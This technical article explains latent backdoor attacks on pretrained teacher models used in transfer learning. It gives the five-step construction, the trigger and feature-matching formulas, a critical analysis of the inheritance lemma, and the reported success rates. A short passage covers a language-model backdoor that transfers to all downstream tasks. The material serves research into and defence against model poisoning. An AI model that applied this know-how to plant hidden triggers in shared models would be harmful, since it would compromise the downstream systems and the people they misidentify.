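# Latent backdoors in teacher models for transfer learning

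## Teacher models, student models and why ordinary backdoors are lost between them

A latent backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a pretrained neural network and that takes effect only after someone else adapts the network to a new task. The rule targets a class that the pretrained network does not have. Once a user adds that class, the network assigns to it inputs that carry a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed the attack and illustrated it with face recognition. An attacker alters a public face-recognition model so that a certain tattoo on anyone's face makes the model's internal response resemble its response to Elon Musk, who is not one of the model's classes. When a company later builds its own system from this model and adds Musk as a class, the system identifies anyone with the tattoo as Musk.

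### How a student model comes from a teacher model

A neural-network classifier is a stack of N layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to combine the numbers from the layer before it, and passes on the results, called activations. The activations an input produces at an internal layer are its feature representation at that layer. In an image model, the early layers respond to lines and edges, and the later ones to more complex shapes. The last layer, called the classification layer, turns the final features into one score per class.

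Training such a stack from nothing is expensive. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, give the example of Google's InceptionV3, which took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. Transfer learning avoids most of the cost. The user downloads a pretrained teacher model, copies its first N − 1 layers, puts a new classification layer on top with one output for each class of the new task, and trains the result, the student model, on local data. During this training the user usually keeps the weights of the first K layers fixed, or frozen, and updates only the last N − K. The number K is the freezing depth. ("Teacher" here does not have its meaning in knowledge distillation, where a student learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs and need not copy any of its layers.)

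The right K depends on how similar the two tasks are and how much data the user has. Wang and colleagues built students for four tasks and compared training only the classification layer, freezing layers up to the best intermediate one, and fine-tuning every layer.

| Student task | Classification layer only (K = N − 1) | Best intermediate K | Full fine-tuning (K = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers copied) | 75.85% |
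| Irises | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| Traffic signs | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| Flowers | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

The face-recognition student could use its teacher's features unchanged because the teacher already recognised 2,622 other faces. The flower-recognition student started from a model trained on everyday objects and performed best when training could update all its layers.

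Users with little data have reason to freeze more of the teacher's layers. With ten images for each of 65 people, the face student still reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture trained from random weights did little better than guessing. With 50 images per person, training only the classification layer gave 97.69%, but training two more layers cut that to 19.1%. A student with many trainable weights and a small dataset is likely to overfit, memorising its training images and doing badly on new ones. Yao and colleagues point out that Google's and Facebook's tutorials of the time accordingly suggested retraining only the last layer.

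### Backdoors, and how to measure them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image. In the usual, targeted form, the model assigns the input to a target class, y_t, chosen by the attacker.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted backdoors by poisoning the training set. They copied some of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, labelled the copies with the output they wanted, and added them to the training set. One of their models classified more than 90% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned images, so a buyer who tested it on clean images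 would have had little reason to reject it.

Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger, is therefore one of the two figures that nearly every study reports. The other is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Researchers do not all count the same inputs. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the field, define the rate over all test samples. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) leave out the samples that belong to the target class anyway. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, report the rate over all samples and add a stricter measure, the flip rate:

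flip rate = (inputs from other classes that the model keeps out of y_t when clean and puts into y_t when triggered) ÷ (all inputs from other classes)

The difference matters most when the student has few classes. Suppose a student sorts 1,000 tissue images, 500 with tumours and 500 without, and labels 90% of each kind correctly. The attacker's target is "no tumour", but the trigger has no effect. With the trigger on every image, the student still labels 450 healthy images and 50 tumour images "no tumour", so the attack success rate over all 1,000 images is 50%. Counting only the tumour images lowers the rate to 10%, all of it ordinary error. The flip rate is zero because the trigger changes no predictions. With 100 equally common classes, the same accuracy and evenly spread errors, a trigger with no effect would score about 1% when all images are counted, too little to be mistaken for a working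 attack.

Jin and colleagues got a similar result when they tested the 2019 latent backdoor on a student that sorts medical images from the Camelyon17 dataset into the same two classes. They retrained every layer. The attack success rate was 57.02%, which alone would suggest that the attack worked more often than not. But the flip rate was 1.89%, meaning that the trigger changed the student's classification of only that share of the tumour images.

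### What replacing the last layers does to a backdoor

In an ordinary backdoor of the *BadNets* kind, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and labels them with a chosen class, such as "speed limit". Training adjusts all the weights until the model assigns images with the trigger to that class. Roughly speaking, the model ends up with features somewhere in its layers that respond to the trigger, and weights near the output that connect those features to the chosen class. Transfer learning discards those weights, because the user replaces the old classification layer with a new one trained on clean data. No image in that data carries the trigger, so nothing in the student's training connects the trigger to any particular class. The class the attacker chose may not even exist in the student. If the user also retrains earlier layers, the updates can overwrite the features that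 respond to the trigger.

Yao and colleagues write that this process completely disrupts any backdoor rule in the teacher. The only directly relevant early experiment supports a weaker claim. Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs with three classes (stop, speed limit, warning) and a yellow square as the trigger. They gave the poisoned images randomly chosen wrong labels instead of a single target label, because the aim was to ruin accuracy. The US model scored 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the square.

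They then acted as an unsuspecting user who wants to classify Swedish signs. They kept the teacher's convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and widened the output from three classes to five. They retrained all three fully connected layers, which turn the features into a decision, from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting student scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a yellow square. A student built the same way from a teacher without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the first student and 2.5 in the second, compared with 85 in the backdoored teacher.

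Gu and colleagues also found that the neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only for the trigger in the US model still fired for it in the Swedish one. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k before releasing the teacher. At k = 20, the student's accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% average drop in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened version, not the plain one. At k = 100, accuracy was 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones, low enough that a user might well have rejected the model.

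The teacher's sensitivity to the trigger survived because it was in layers that nobody retrained. The student still made more mistakes on signs with the trigger, but most of the damage was gone, and the attacker could not choose which mistakes it made. A random-target backdoor is a poor test of whether that control can carry over, because it had no chosen class to pass on. But Gao and colleagues describe the same limit for another early attack, by Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker tampers with a published model and redistributes it. If a victim uses that model for transfer learning, the trigger somewhat lowers the student's accuracy but cannot steer inputs to a chosen label, because the attacker does not know what the new labels will be.

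### Two attacks through shared features

In 2018 two groups got around the problem of the missing label by working with the teacher's features. Wang and colleagues left the teacher unaltered. They assumed an attacker who can read the teacher's weights, as anyone can with a public model, and who knows which layers the student froze but cannot see inside the student. The attacker takes a source image x and an image x_t of the class to imitate, and searches for a slightly altered image x′ that minimises D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) while keeping d(x′, x) below a budget P. T_K is the teacher's output at layer K, D is the distance between two such outputs, and d measures how visibly the image has changed. Every later layer works only from layer K's output, so if two images match exactly at layer K, the student must give them the same label, whatever its later layers have learned. In practice the match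 is approximate. Over 1,000 random image pairs per task, the altered image got the intended label in 92.6% of cases for faces and 95.9% for irises, where the students had trained only their classification layer, in 43.7% for traffic signs (ten layers frozen), and in 1.1% for flowers (none frozen). Wang and colleagues conclude that success depends strongly on the transfer method. The trend is clear, though the four students also differed in task, in permitted distortion and partly in architecture. For comparison, they built adversarial images against the teacher's own classification layer, and fewer than 0.3% of those caused any error in the students.

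Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did change the teacher. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* splits a system into a feature extractor f, which the developer downloads, and a classifier g, which the developer adds. The attacker picks one particular input, such as one patient's skin image, and a reference input from the class the attacker wants it assigned to. The attacker then finds the features that matter most for each input and adjusts a small set of weights in f to move the first input's features towards the second's. Weights that matter much for the reference input are left unchanged, as a rough way to preserve the model's other behaviour. In a skin-cancer screening system based on InceptionV3, with well-chosen settings, 98% of the chosen inputs received the attacker's diagnosis, while accuracy on other images changed by 0.1 points on the teacher's original task and 0.3 on the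 new one. Under suitable settings, success stayed above 96% in three applications even after the developer had retrained the whole system for 500 epochs (passes over the data). Ji and colleagues call the chosen input a "trigger", which can be confusing because, as Gao and colleagues remark, the attack does not generalise to other inputs. It works for that input and for slightly noisy or blurred versions of it, but there is no pattern that one could stamp on a different image. The two papers also disagree about what the attacker must know. Ji and colleagues say that the two inputs are enough, while Gao and colleagues hold that the attacker needs to know the student's task and have a small dataset for it.

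### The attacker's position in the 2019 proposal

Three of the four people who developed the latent backdoor (Yao, Zheng and Zhao) had worked on the attack by Wang and colleagues. The latent backdoor also imitates a target's features, but it is built into the teacher's weights. It ties a trigger to features at an internal layer so that one pattern would work on any input.

The attacker has the computing power to train or retrain the teacher, which he releases for others to adapt. He also has clean samples of the future class y_t. In the controlled experiments he has at most 50, and in the more realistic trials he gets them by photographing a street sign or searching the web for headshots. If the student's task differs from the teacher's, he also needs surrogate data. For example, to attack an iris scanner through a face-recognition teacher, he collects iris images of people other than the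 target.

The attacker never sees the student's training data and takes no part in its training. To use the backdoor, he only has to add the recorded trigger to an input. Ordinary backdoors of the period required much more access, because the attacker had to reach the training data or training process of the model he wanted to subvert.

The attacker does not control how many layers the victim freezes or whether the student includes the target class y_t. Yao and colleagues have him recommend, in the teacher's documentation, which layers to freeze, as honest providers do, and they assume that the victim follows the advice. He has to guess the class, because the trigger has no class to activate in a student that never adds y_t. In their example, an attacker who wants a White House face-recognition system to take him for a future US president does not know who will win, so he has to plant a separate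 backdoor for each plausible candidate.

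## The construction, and the argument that students inherit it

Yao and colleagues train the teacher so that triggered images produce features like those of y_t images at a layer the student is likely to freeze. The attacker cannot give triggered images a false label, as *BadNets* does, because the finished teacher has no label for y_t.

Yao, Li and colleagues illustrate the attack with an example in their talk slides, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. A doctoral student wants her supervisor's access rights so that she can approve her own thesis. She hides a backdoor aimed at her supervisor's face in a public teacher model that recognises celebrities. Five years later, her department has built a face-recognition system from that model, with faculty members as its classes.

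### The five steps

1. The attacker temporarily teaches the model the target class. He replaces the teacher's classification layer with one that has outputs for y_t and for the classes in his surrogate data, and retrains the model on both sets of images. In the example, these are photographs of the supervisor and of other people. Yao and colleagues consider this step particularly important when the teacher's task is far from the student's, as with a face model and an iris scanner.

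2. He chooses the trigger. He fixes its position and shape in advance, for instance a square in one corner. He then searches for the colours that bring the features of any image at the injection layer, K_t, as close as possible to those of y_t. The model's weights do not change in this step.

3. He ties the trigger to the class's features. With the pattern fixed, he trains the weights so that triggered images come still closer to y_t's features at layer K_t, while the model continues to classify clean images correctly.

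4. He restores the original classification layer. The model's classes are once more the celebrities it started with, and y_t is no longer among them. The trigger rule survives the exchange because it lies in the first K_t layers, which this step leaves alone.

5. He releases the teacher and advises users to freeze the first K layers, where K is at least K_t.

Step 4 leaves the original classification layer mismatched with the rest of the model, because the layer was trained on the original model's features and steps 1 and 3 have changed them. In his doctoral dissertation, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems*, Yao (2020) adds that the attacker can retrain this layer on the original task, which he describes as restoring the teacher's normal accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a teacher also looks normal under inspection.

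The attacker must choose the injection layer K_t before he knows how many layers any student will freeze. An early layer is better for him because more students will freeze it and every layer before it. But early convolutional layers output far more values than later ones, and Yao and colleagues report that the training in step 3 often failed to converge there. Their attacker therefore uses the earliest layer at which it does converge. As a practical rule, Yao's dissertation has the attacker set a minimum acceptable success rate and use the earliest layer that reaches it.

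### The formulas for steps 2 and 3

An image x is a grid of pixel values. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is a grid holding the trigger's colours. The poisoned image is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) ∘ x + m ∘ Δ

where ∘ multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it.

Write F(x) for the feature representation of x at layer K_t, and D for the dissimilarity of two such representations. Yao and colleagues use the mean squared error for D, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In step 2 the attacker looks for

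Δ* = the Δ that minimises Σ_x Σ_{x_t} D( F(A(x, m, Δ)), F(x_t) )

Here x runs over all the attacker's images, and x_t runs over the attacker's clean images of the target class. The formula compares every poisoned image with every clean target image.

For step 3 he needs a single vector to stand for the target class:

φ = the vector v that minimises Σ_{x_t} D( v, F(x_t) )

With the mean squared error, φ is the ordinary average of the target images' features. If two photographs of the supervisor gave the features (3, 5) and (5, 3), φ would be (4, 4). *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, also describes φ as the average representation of the target class.

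Although φ does not appear in the trigger objective, the search in step 2 aims at the same point. For any vector v and n target images,

(1/n) Σ_{x_t} ‖v − F(x_t)‖² = ‖v − φ‖² + (1/n) Σ_{x_t} ‖φ − F(x_t)‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The last sum measures how widely the target's own images scatter around their average, and the trigger has no influence on it. Bringing a poisoned image close to all the target images therefore amounts to bringing it close to φ.

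In step 3 the attacker trains the weights θ to reduce the following loss over all his images:

J(θ; x, y) = ℓ( y, M_θ(x) ) + λ · D( F_θ(A(x, m, Δ*)), φ )

M_θ(x) is the model's output for the clean image x, y is the image's true label, and ℓ is the usual classification loss, which is large when the model gives the true class a low score. λ weights the feature term relative to the classification term. The loss uses each image twice, once clean with its true label and once with the trigger, where only its features count, so the attacker never gives a triggered image a false label.

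With the feature term alone, a model could match triggered images to φ perfectly by giving every image the same features, but it could not then tell any two classes apart. The classification term prevents this. It is also the only term that trains the layers after K_t, because the features at K_t do not depend on those layers. The attacker can therefore discard the temporary classification layer without losing the backdoor.

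The average φ in the loss comes from the model's own features, so it changes as the weights change. Yao and colleagues compute it from "the present model" but don't say whether they update it during training. If an attacker computed φ once and the features of clean images of y_t then moved away from it, a low loss would overstate how closely triggered images match clean ones. The student's behavior depends on how close the features of those two sets of images are in the finished teacher.

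Pang and colleagues compare the attack with others using a general backdoor loss, in which one term rewards the target label on triggered inputs and another rewards correct labels on clean ones. An attacker who does not know the victim's classifier cannot compute the term for triggered inputs, so he must either use a surrogate classifier or, as in the latent backdoor, replace the term with the distance to φ. Their overview also lists the latent backdoor among the attacks that do not optimise the trigger. This conflicts with step 2, and Yao and colleagues found that random patterns worked much less well.

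### Lemma 1

In their abstract, Yao and colleagues write that all students automatically inherit the backdoor, but they try to prove a narrower claim. Under their Lemma 1, the latent backdoor becomes a live backdoor "with a high probability" if the student's training freezes at least the first K_t layers and y_t is one of the student's classes. In 2026, Jin and colleagues still described the attack as dependent on frozen layers and on an attacker who anticipates the target class.

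The proof relies on the student copying the teacher's first K_t layers and never changing them. An image therefore produces the same features at layer K_t in both models. Triggered images and clean images of y_t have similar features there in the teacher, so they do in the student too. The student's later layers work only from the output of layer K_t, so the similarity carries over to the final classification, however those layers were trained. A well-trained student classifies clean images with high accuracy, so it will assign triggered images to y_t "with the same probability".

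The first step of the argument holds as long as the same pixels reach the first layer. If the student crops or rescales images differently from the teacher, its frozen layers may receive a somewhat different trigger.

The next step of the argument depends on what "similar" means. It holds for identical features, the case Wang and colleagues started from in 2018. They added that in networks such as ResNet50, where shortcut connections carry information past several layers at once, the principle holds between blocks of layers, because each block receives information only from the block before it. If an attacker matched features in the middle of a block, a shortcut could still carry different information past the matched layer.

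If the features are only similar, the conclusion may not hold, because two points can lie close together on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and a later layer can magnify a small difference. Whether it holds depends on how small the difference is and how far away the nearest boundary is, and the proof includes neither quantity.

The final step, about probability, is the weakest. The student's accuracy is an average over clean images of all its classes, which may scatter widely, whereas the attack's success depends on triggered images, which the attacker has gathered around one point. The two percentages need not be equal, and in the original experiments they differed. In three of the four tasks the attack succeeded every time, although the students' accuracy on clean images was only 85.6% to 91.8%. Conversely, a student with 65 equally common classes could misclassify every image of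 y_t and still reach 98% accuracy, but it would be a poor candidate for the attack.

The attacker's images of the target also differ from the student's. The attacker computes φ from his own pictures, perhaps taken from the web, while the student learns where y_t lies from the victim's pictures. If the victim photographs the supervisor in different light and from a different angle, φ may fall near the edge of the region the student assigns to y_t, or outside it.

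Yao repeats the lemma and its proof in the dissertation, again without quantifying "high probability". We can calculate that probability for the simplest kind of student with a few lines of algebra.

### A bound for a linear classification layer

Take a student that trains only its classification layer, and let the attacker have injected the trigger at the layer just before it, so that K_t = K = N − 1. Yao and colleagues built their students for handwritten digits and irises in this way. The classification layer has a weight vector w_j and a constant b_j for each class j. From a feature vector h it computes the score

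s_j(h) = w_j · h + b_j

and the student chooses the class with the highest score. (The softmax function that usually follows turns scores into probabilities and keeps their order.)

Write w_t and b_t for the weights and constant of y_t. At the average target feature φ, the score of y_t exceeds that of class j by the margin

M_j = (w_t − w_j) · φ + (b_t − b_j)

Now let h be the features of a triggered image, at a distance of at most e from φ. Its lead over class j is

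s_t(h) − s_j(h) = M_j + (w_t − w_j) · (h − φ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never lower than minus the product of their lengths. Hence

s_t(h) − s_j(h) ≥ M_j − e‖w_t − w_j‖

The student therefore classifies the triggered image as y_t if, for every other class j,

M_j > e‖w_t − w_j‖

Dividing by ‖w_t − w_j‖ turns the left-hand side into the distance from φ to the boundary between y_t and class j. Let r be the smallest of these distances. The condition is then e < r, so a ball of radius e around φ does not touch any boundary of y_t's region. This condition guarantees the label but is not necessary, because an image can lie far from φ in a direction with no boundary.

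This makes the lemma's "high probability" measurable. If φ lies inside y_t's region, the attack success rate is at least the share of triggered images whose features fall within r of φ. One can also connect this share to the attacker's training loss. If the average squared distance of the triggered images' features from φ is Q, then by Markov's inequality at most Q/r² of the images have features r or more away.

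The loss can be small even when the distance is large, though, because the mean squared error divides the squared distance by the number of entries in the vector. Layer 14 of VGG-Face, the network used in the face experiments, outputs 4,096 numbers. A mean squared error of 0.01 there would correspond to a squared distance of about 41, or a distance of about 6.4, which may be small or large depending on r.

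The attacker can reduce e by training longer or on more data, but he has no direct control over r, which depends on the student's other classes and on the images the victim trains with. Suppose the supervisor's brother also works in the department. A student with both men as classes probably has a boundary close to φ, so a match that would otherwise be good enough may fail. The attacker cannot compute r for a student that does not exist yet, but he could estimate it by building students of his own.

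In the linear case, the proof can use the assumption of a "well-trained" student to place φ in the region for y_t. Because scores are linear, the margin at φ equals the average of the margins at the individual target images. If the student recognises all the attacker's clean photographs of y_t, each of those margins is positive, so the margin at φ is positive too. However, good accuracy on y_t does not determine how far φ lies from the edge of that region.

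### Trainable layers after the injection layer

In the traffic-sign and face experiments, Yao and colleagues left one trainable layer between the injection layer and the classification layer. For faces, they injected the trigger at layer 14 of 16, and student training updated layer 15 and the new layer 16. The lemma covers this case because the first K_t layers stay frozen, but the bound needs a correction.

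Let G be everything the student computes between layer K_t and the classification layer. The scores now depend on G(h), so the margin has to be taken at G(φ), and the relevant distance is the one between G(h) and G(φ). If G never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, the sufficient condition becomes

margin at G(φ) > L · e · ‖w_t − w_j‖ for every other class j

For a fully connected layer with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, L is at most the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector. For several such layers, L is at most the product of their factors. The student's training sets these weights after the attacker has finished, so he does not know L either. The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes the mismatch between h and φ points in the direction the student stretches most.

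When a linear classification layer directly follows K_t, a student that labels the target's images correctly must also label the average of their features correctly. This no longer holds if a trainable non-linear layer comes in between. For example, the student may correctly classify features typical of the supervisor with and without glasses, but misclassify the point halfway between them. If the attacker's photographs are evenly divided between the two kinds, φ could be that halfway point. The student would then recognise every clean photograph but still not assign triggered images to y_t. The success rates measured on faces and traffic signs suggest that this did not happen there, but the proof does not rule it out.

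Yao and colleagues say that students inherit the backdoor "regardless of how transfer learning updates the non-frozen layers". This is true when a triggered input and a target-class input have identical feature vectors, because later layers cannot separate them. The claim is too strong when the match is only approximate, since later layers can separate vectors that differ slightly.

### A worked example in two dimensions

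Suppose the last frozen layer outputs only two numbers. The student has three classes, A, B and y_t, whose images have average features (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and it assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. This is equivalent to a linear classifier in which each class's weight vector is its average and its constant term is minus half the squared length of that average.

Before the attack, a clean photograph of person A lands near (4, 0). The same photograph with the trigger on it lands at (3.8, 3.7). Its distance from y_t's average is √(0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.36, and the student classifies it as y_t.

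The bound gives the same answer. The weight vectors of y_t and A are (4, 4) and (4, 0), and their difference, (0, 4), has length 4. At φ = (4, 4) the scores are 16 for y_t and 8 for A, a margin of 8. The condition holds because this margin exceeds 0.36 × 4 ≈ 1.44. The calculation for B gives the same figures. The nearest boundaries are 2 away from φ, so every triggered image that lands less than 2 from φ is classified as y_t. If the average squared distance of triggered images from φ were 0.13, the same as this image's squared distance, at most 0.13/2², or about 3%, of them could lie 2 or more away.

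If the victim then retrains an earlier layer on clean images, and we assume for simplicity that the three class averages stay where they were, the triggered photograph of A now lands at (4.1, 0.6).

| Triggered image of A | Features | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to y_t | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers frozen | (3.8, 3.7) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 0.36 | y_t |
| An earlier layer retrained | (4.1, 0.6) | 0.61 | 5.33 | 3.40 | A |

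The trigger still moves the image's features slightly, from about 0 to 0.6 in the second coordinate, but no longer far enough to change the label. Clean images get the same labels as before, so the victim could not tell from the accuracy figures that a backdoor had been there or that it had gone.

The example was built to show the backdoor failing, but the lemma does not imply that it will fail. The lemma's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they no longer hold when the student retrains a layer at or before K_t. The student's training loss on clean images neither keeps triggered images near φ nor pushes them away. If the photograph had landed at (4.1, 2.3), it would have lost more than a third of its movement towards y_t, but the student would still have classified it as y_t. Determining how far triggered images move in real networks requires experiments that vary which layers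 the student retrains.

### Students that never add the target class

The lemma's other condition is that the student's classes include y_t. Yao adds in the dissertation that the class must represent the same thing but can have a different name. A backdoor aimed at Elon Musk works whether the student labels him "Musk" or "Tesla Founder", because the label doesn't affect where his photographs are in feature space.

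If nobody resembling y_t is among the student's classes, the attacker cannot get the label he wanted, but the argument behind the lemma suggests that the trigger still has an effect. With the first K_t layers frozen, triggered images gather around φ whatever classes the student has. The student has to assign φ to one of its classes, so it will tend to give all triggered images the same label. The bound applies again, with the class whose region contains φ in place of y_t. This is an inference from the construction, and Yao and colleagues do not report a test of it.

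In the two-dimensional example, removing y_t leaves the averages A (4, 0) and B (0, 4), and φ is equidistant from them. An image at (3.8, 3.7) is 3.71 from A and 3.81 from B, so the student narrowly assigns it to A. If triggered photographs of A and of B both landed there, the trigger would change nothing for A and would turn B into A. A slightly different landing point would reverse this. Now add a class C with its average at (5, 5). The same image is only 1.77 from C, so the student would put every triggered image that lands there into C. The trigger's effect on such a student can thus range from slight to severe, depending on where the student's own classes lie.

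The nearest published parallel is *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), which concerns language models. The attacker makes a pretrained model output a fixed vector whenever a trigger appears, without reference to any class. A user then adds a classification layer and fine-tunes the model. The trigger produces whichever label the new layer assigns to that vector. The attacker cannot predict this label because it depends on the dataset, the random starting weights and the course of training. To improve the chances of success, the attacker plants several triggers with different vectors, hoping that they will produce different labels. The latent backdoor's φ would have a similarly unpredictable effect in a student without y_t, although in that case the attacker planted the vector for a specific class that the student lacks.

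Yao trained one student from an infected teacher with the target class, y_t, removed from the student's task. He then ran Neural Cleanse on the student, a detection method that searches, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the model assign many images to that class. It found no backdoor. But Neural Cleanse also failed to recover the trigger from a student with a working backdoor, so this result provides little evidence about whether the trigger still had an effect. Yao does not report which labels the student trained without y_t gave to triggered images, which would show whether it did.

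Later attacks on pretrained image encoders, the feature-extracting parts of such models, leave the same gap. *BadEncoder* (2021) aims to make triggered images receive the attacker's chosen class in the tasks he targets, but its stated goal for other tasks covers only accuracy on clean images. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) claims success for any later task that contains the target class, and reports success rates of 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1% on three tasks drawn at random from ImageNet with that class included. Those figures support the idea that one poisoned model can work against several students whose other classes the attacker does not know, but they do not cover students without the target class.

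A student without y_t may also acquire it later. In the White House scenario of Yao and colleagues, the staff add a new president to a face-recognition system after the election. If they keep the teacher's first K_t layers unchanged and train the new class on top, both conditions of the lemma then hold. The trigger could have caused arbitrary errors or none for years, but once the president is added, it would produce the label the attacker intended.

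## The original experiments on student models

Yao and colleagues tested the latent backdoor on four recognition tasks, and then in three trials for which they collected pictures of the target separately from the student's training data. In all the results below, at least the first K_t layers of the student were frozen, as the attacker's documentation recommends, so the results test inheritance under the conditions of Lemma 1. The preprint dates from May 2019, and Yao and colleagues presented the paper at a security conference in London that November. The slides of their talk and Yao's dissertation repeat the preprint's success rates and accuracies.

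### Four controlled tasks

For each task, the researchers chose one of the student's classes at random as y_t. They gave some of its images to the attacker and kept those images out of the student's training data. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner that covered 4% of the image.

| Task | Teacher's classes | Student's classes | Attacker's images of y_t | K_t and K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
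| Digits | Handwritten 0 to 4 | Handwritten 5 to 9 | 45 | Both 3, of 4 layers |
| Traffic signs | 43 German signs | 17 US signs | 50 | Both 6, of 8 |
| Faces | 2,622 people | 65 other people | 45 | Both 14, of 16 |
| Irises | The same 2,622 faces | Irises of 520 people | 3 | Both 15, of 16 |

The face teacher is VGG-Face, a public model trained on 2.6 million photographs. The iris student starts from the same model, but because irises look so different from faces, the attacker first retrains it on the irises of 480 people who are not among the student's 520. All the networks are plain sequences of convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected layers. The study includes no transformers or encoders trained on unlabelled images, so its figures can't be assumed to hold for those models.

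The next table gives the main results, together with those for an attacker who has only one image of the target.

| Task | Attack success | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher | Attack success with one image (average) | Clean accuracy with one image (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 46.6% | 97.5% |
| Traffic signs | 100.0% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 70.1% | 83.6% |
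| Faces | 100.0% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Irises | 100.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 78.6% | 91.1% |

Yao and colleagues measured attack success by putting the trigger on images from the attacker's own source. They tested the digit student, which classifies only 5 to 9, on triggered images of 0 to 4, and the student for US signs on German ones. None of these images belongs to y_t, so the success rates are not inflated by target-class images, as they would be for a student with few classes. Yao and colleagues do not report how often the student assigns the same images to y_t without the trigger. The digit student must assign every image to one of its five classes, so if it spread its predictions evenly, a fifth of the images would land in y_t anyway. That hardly changes the interpretation of a 96.6% success rate, and the effect is negligible with 65 or 520 classes. Yao and colleagues also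 tried the trigger on the student's own kind of test images and say that the success rate matched, but they do not give the figures.

The test sets were fairly large, from 340 traffic signs to 5,000 digits, so the choice of target class and random variation between training runs are probably greater sources of uncertainty than test set size. For the attack with several target images, Yao and colleagues report one success rate per task, without the spread across targets or runs.

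They also do not report results for an ordinary backdoor in the same teachers. Yao writes in the dissertation that experiments confirmed transfer learning destroys ordinary triggers, but the chapter gives no figures for those experiments. The 100% success rates show that the latent backdoor survives transfer learning, but the tables do not show how much better it does than a *BadNets* backdoor under identical conditions.

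### The loss of accuracy on faces

Yao and colleagues call the accuracy of students from infected teachers "comparable" to that of students from clean ones. They also write, in both the preprint and their slides, that the attack "does not compromise the model accuracy" of the student. This is a fair description of the digit, traffic-sign and iris students, but the face student's accuracy was 97.4% with a clean teacher and 91.8% with an infected one. The infected teacher's student therefore misidentified more than three times as many clean faces, 8.2% compared with 2.6%.

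Small differences in these tables mean little. In a later trial, Yao and colleagues used the same process and US dataset to build another traffic-sign student from an infected teacher with a different target. Its accuracy was 88.8%, against 85.6% for the student here. Since the students of two infected teachers differed by 3.2 points, the 0.9-point gain over the clean teacher's student is hard to interpret.

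The face result differs because the loss of clean accuracy recurs. Yao and colleagues repeated the face attack with K_t and K at 14 or 15, in the three combinations that keep K_t frozen. The attack succeeded every time, and the students' clean accuracy was 91.8%, 91.4% and 94.0%. It averaged 90.2% in the runs with a single target image. Students of a clean teacher got 97.4% or 97.7%; the preprint gives both figures for K = 14, in different places. For irises, the same three combinations lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

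Yao and colleagues do not explain the loss. Retraining the face model to insert the backdoor may have caused it. To save computation, the researchers cut the attacker's surrogate data to about 3,000 images of 31 people, and retraining on this data may have made the features that VGG-Face had learned from thousands of people less general. If so, an attacker with more data could avoid some of the loss, but the experiments do not test this.

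On the face task, the attack was less stealthy than the paper claims. A victim who trains only one student has no second student to compare its 91.8% accuracy with. But Wang and colleagues had reported 98.00% in 2018 for a student with 65 faces and 14 of 16 layers copied, and a victim who knew that figure could have suspected a problem with the downloaded teacher model.

### Attacks with one image of the target

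With a single target image, the average φ that the attacker trains towards is the features of that image, so φ will be unusual if the photograph is. Yao and colleagues ran this version of the attack 20 times per task, or 16 times for irises because the dataset has only 16 images of each person. The success rate fell least for faces, to 92.4%, and most for digits, to 46.6%.

The published results are only averages, so an average of 70.1% for traffic signs could mean that every photograph gave roughly 70%, or that most gave nearly 100% and the rest almost nothing. The second is more likely because the attacker gathers all triggered images around one point, which the student either classifies as y_t or doesn't. In that case, one good photograph would be nearly all an attacker needs, but an attacker with a bad one would fail almost completely and might not find out until he tried the trigger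 on the victim's system.

Yao and colleagues attribute the poor result on digits to the small network, which has less freedom to adjust its features. They expect real teachers, which are large, to behave more like the face model. That may be right, but the tasks also differ in the kind of image, the number of classes and the layers the student trains, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of network size. The missing baseline also matters most for the digit result, since a trigger with no effect could score about 20%.

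### The trigger, the surrogate data and the injection layer

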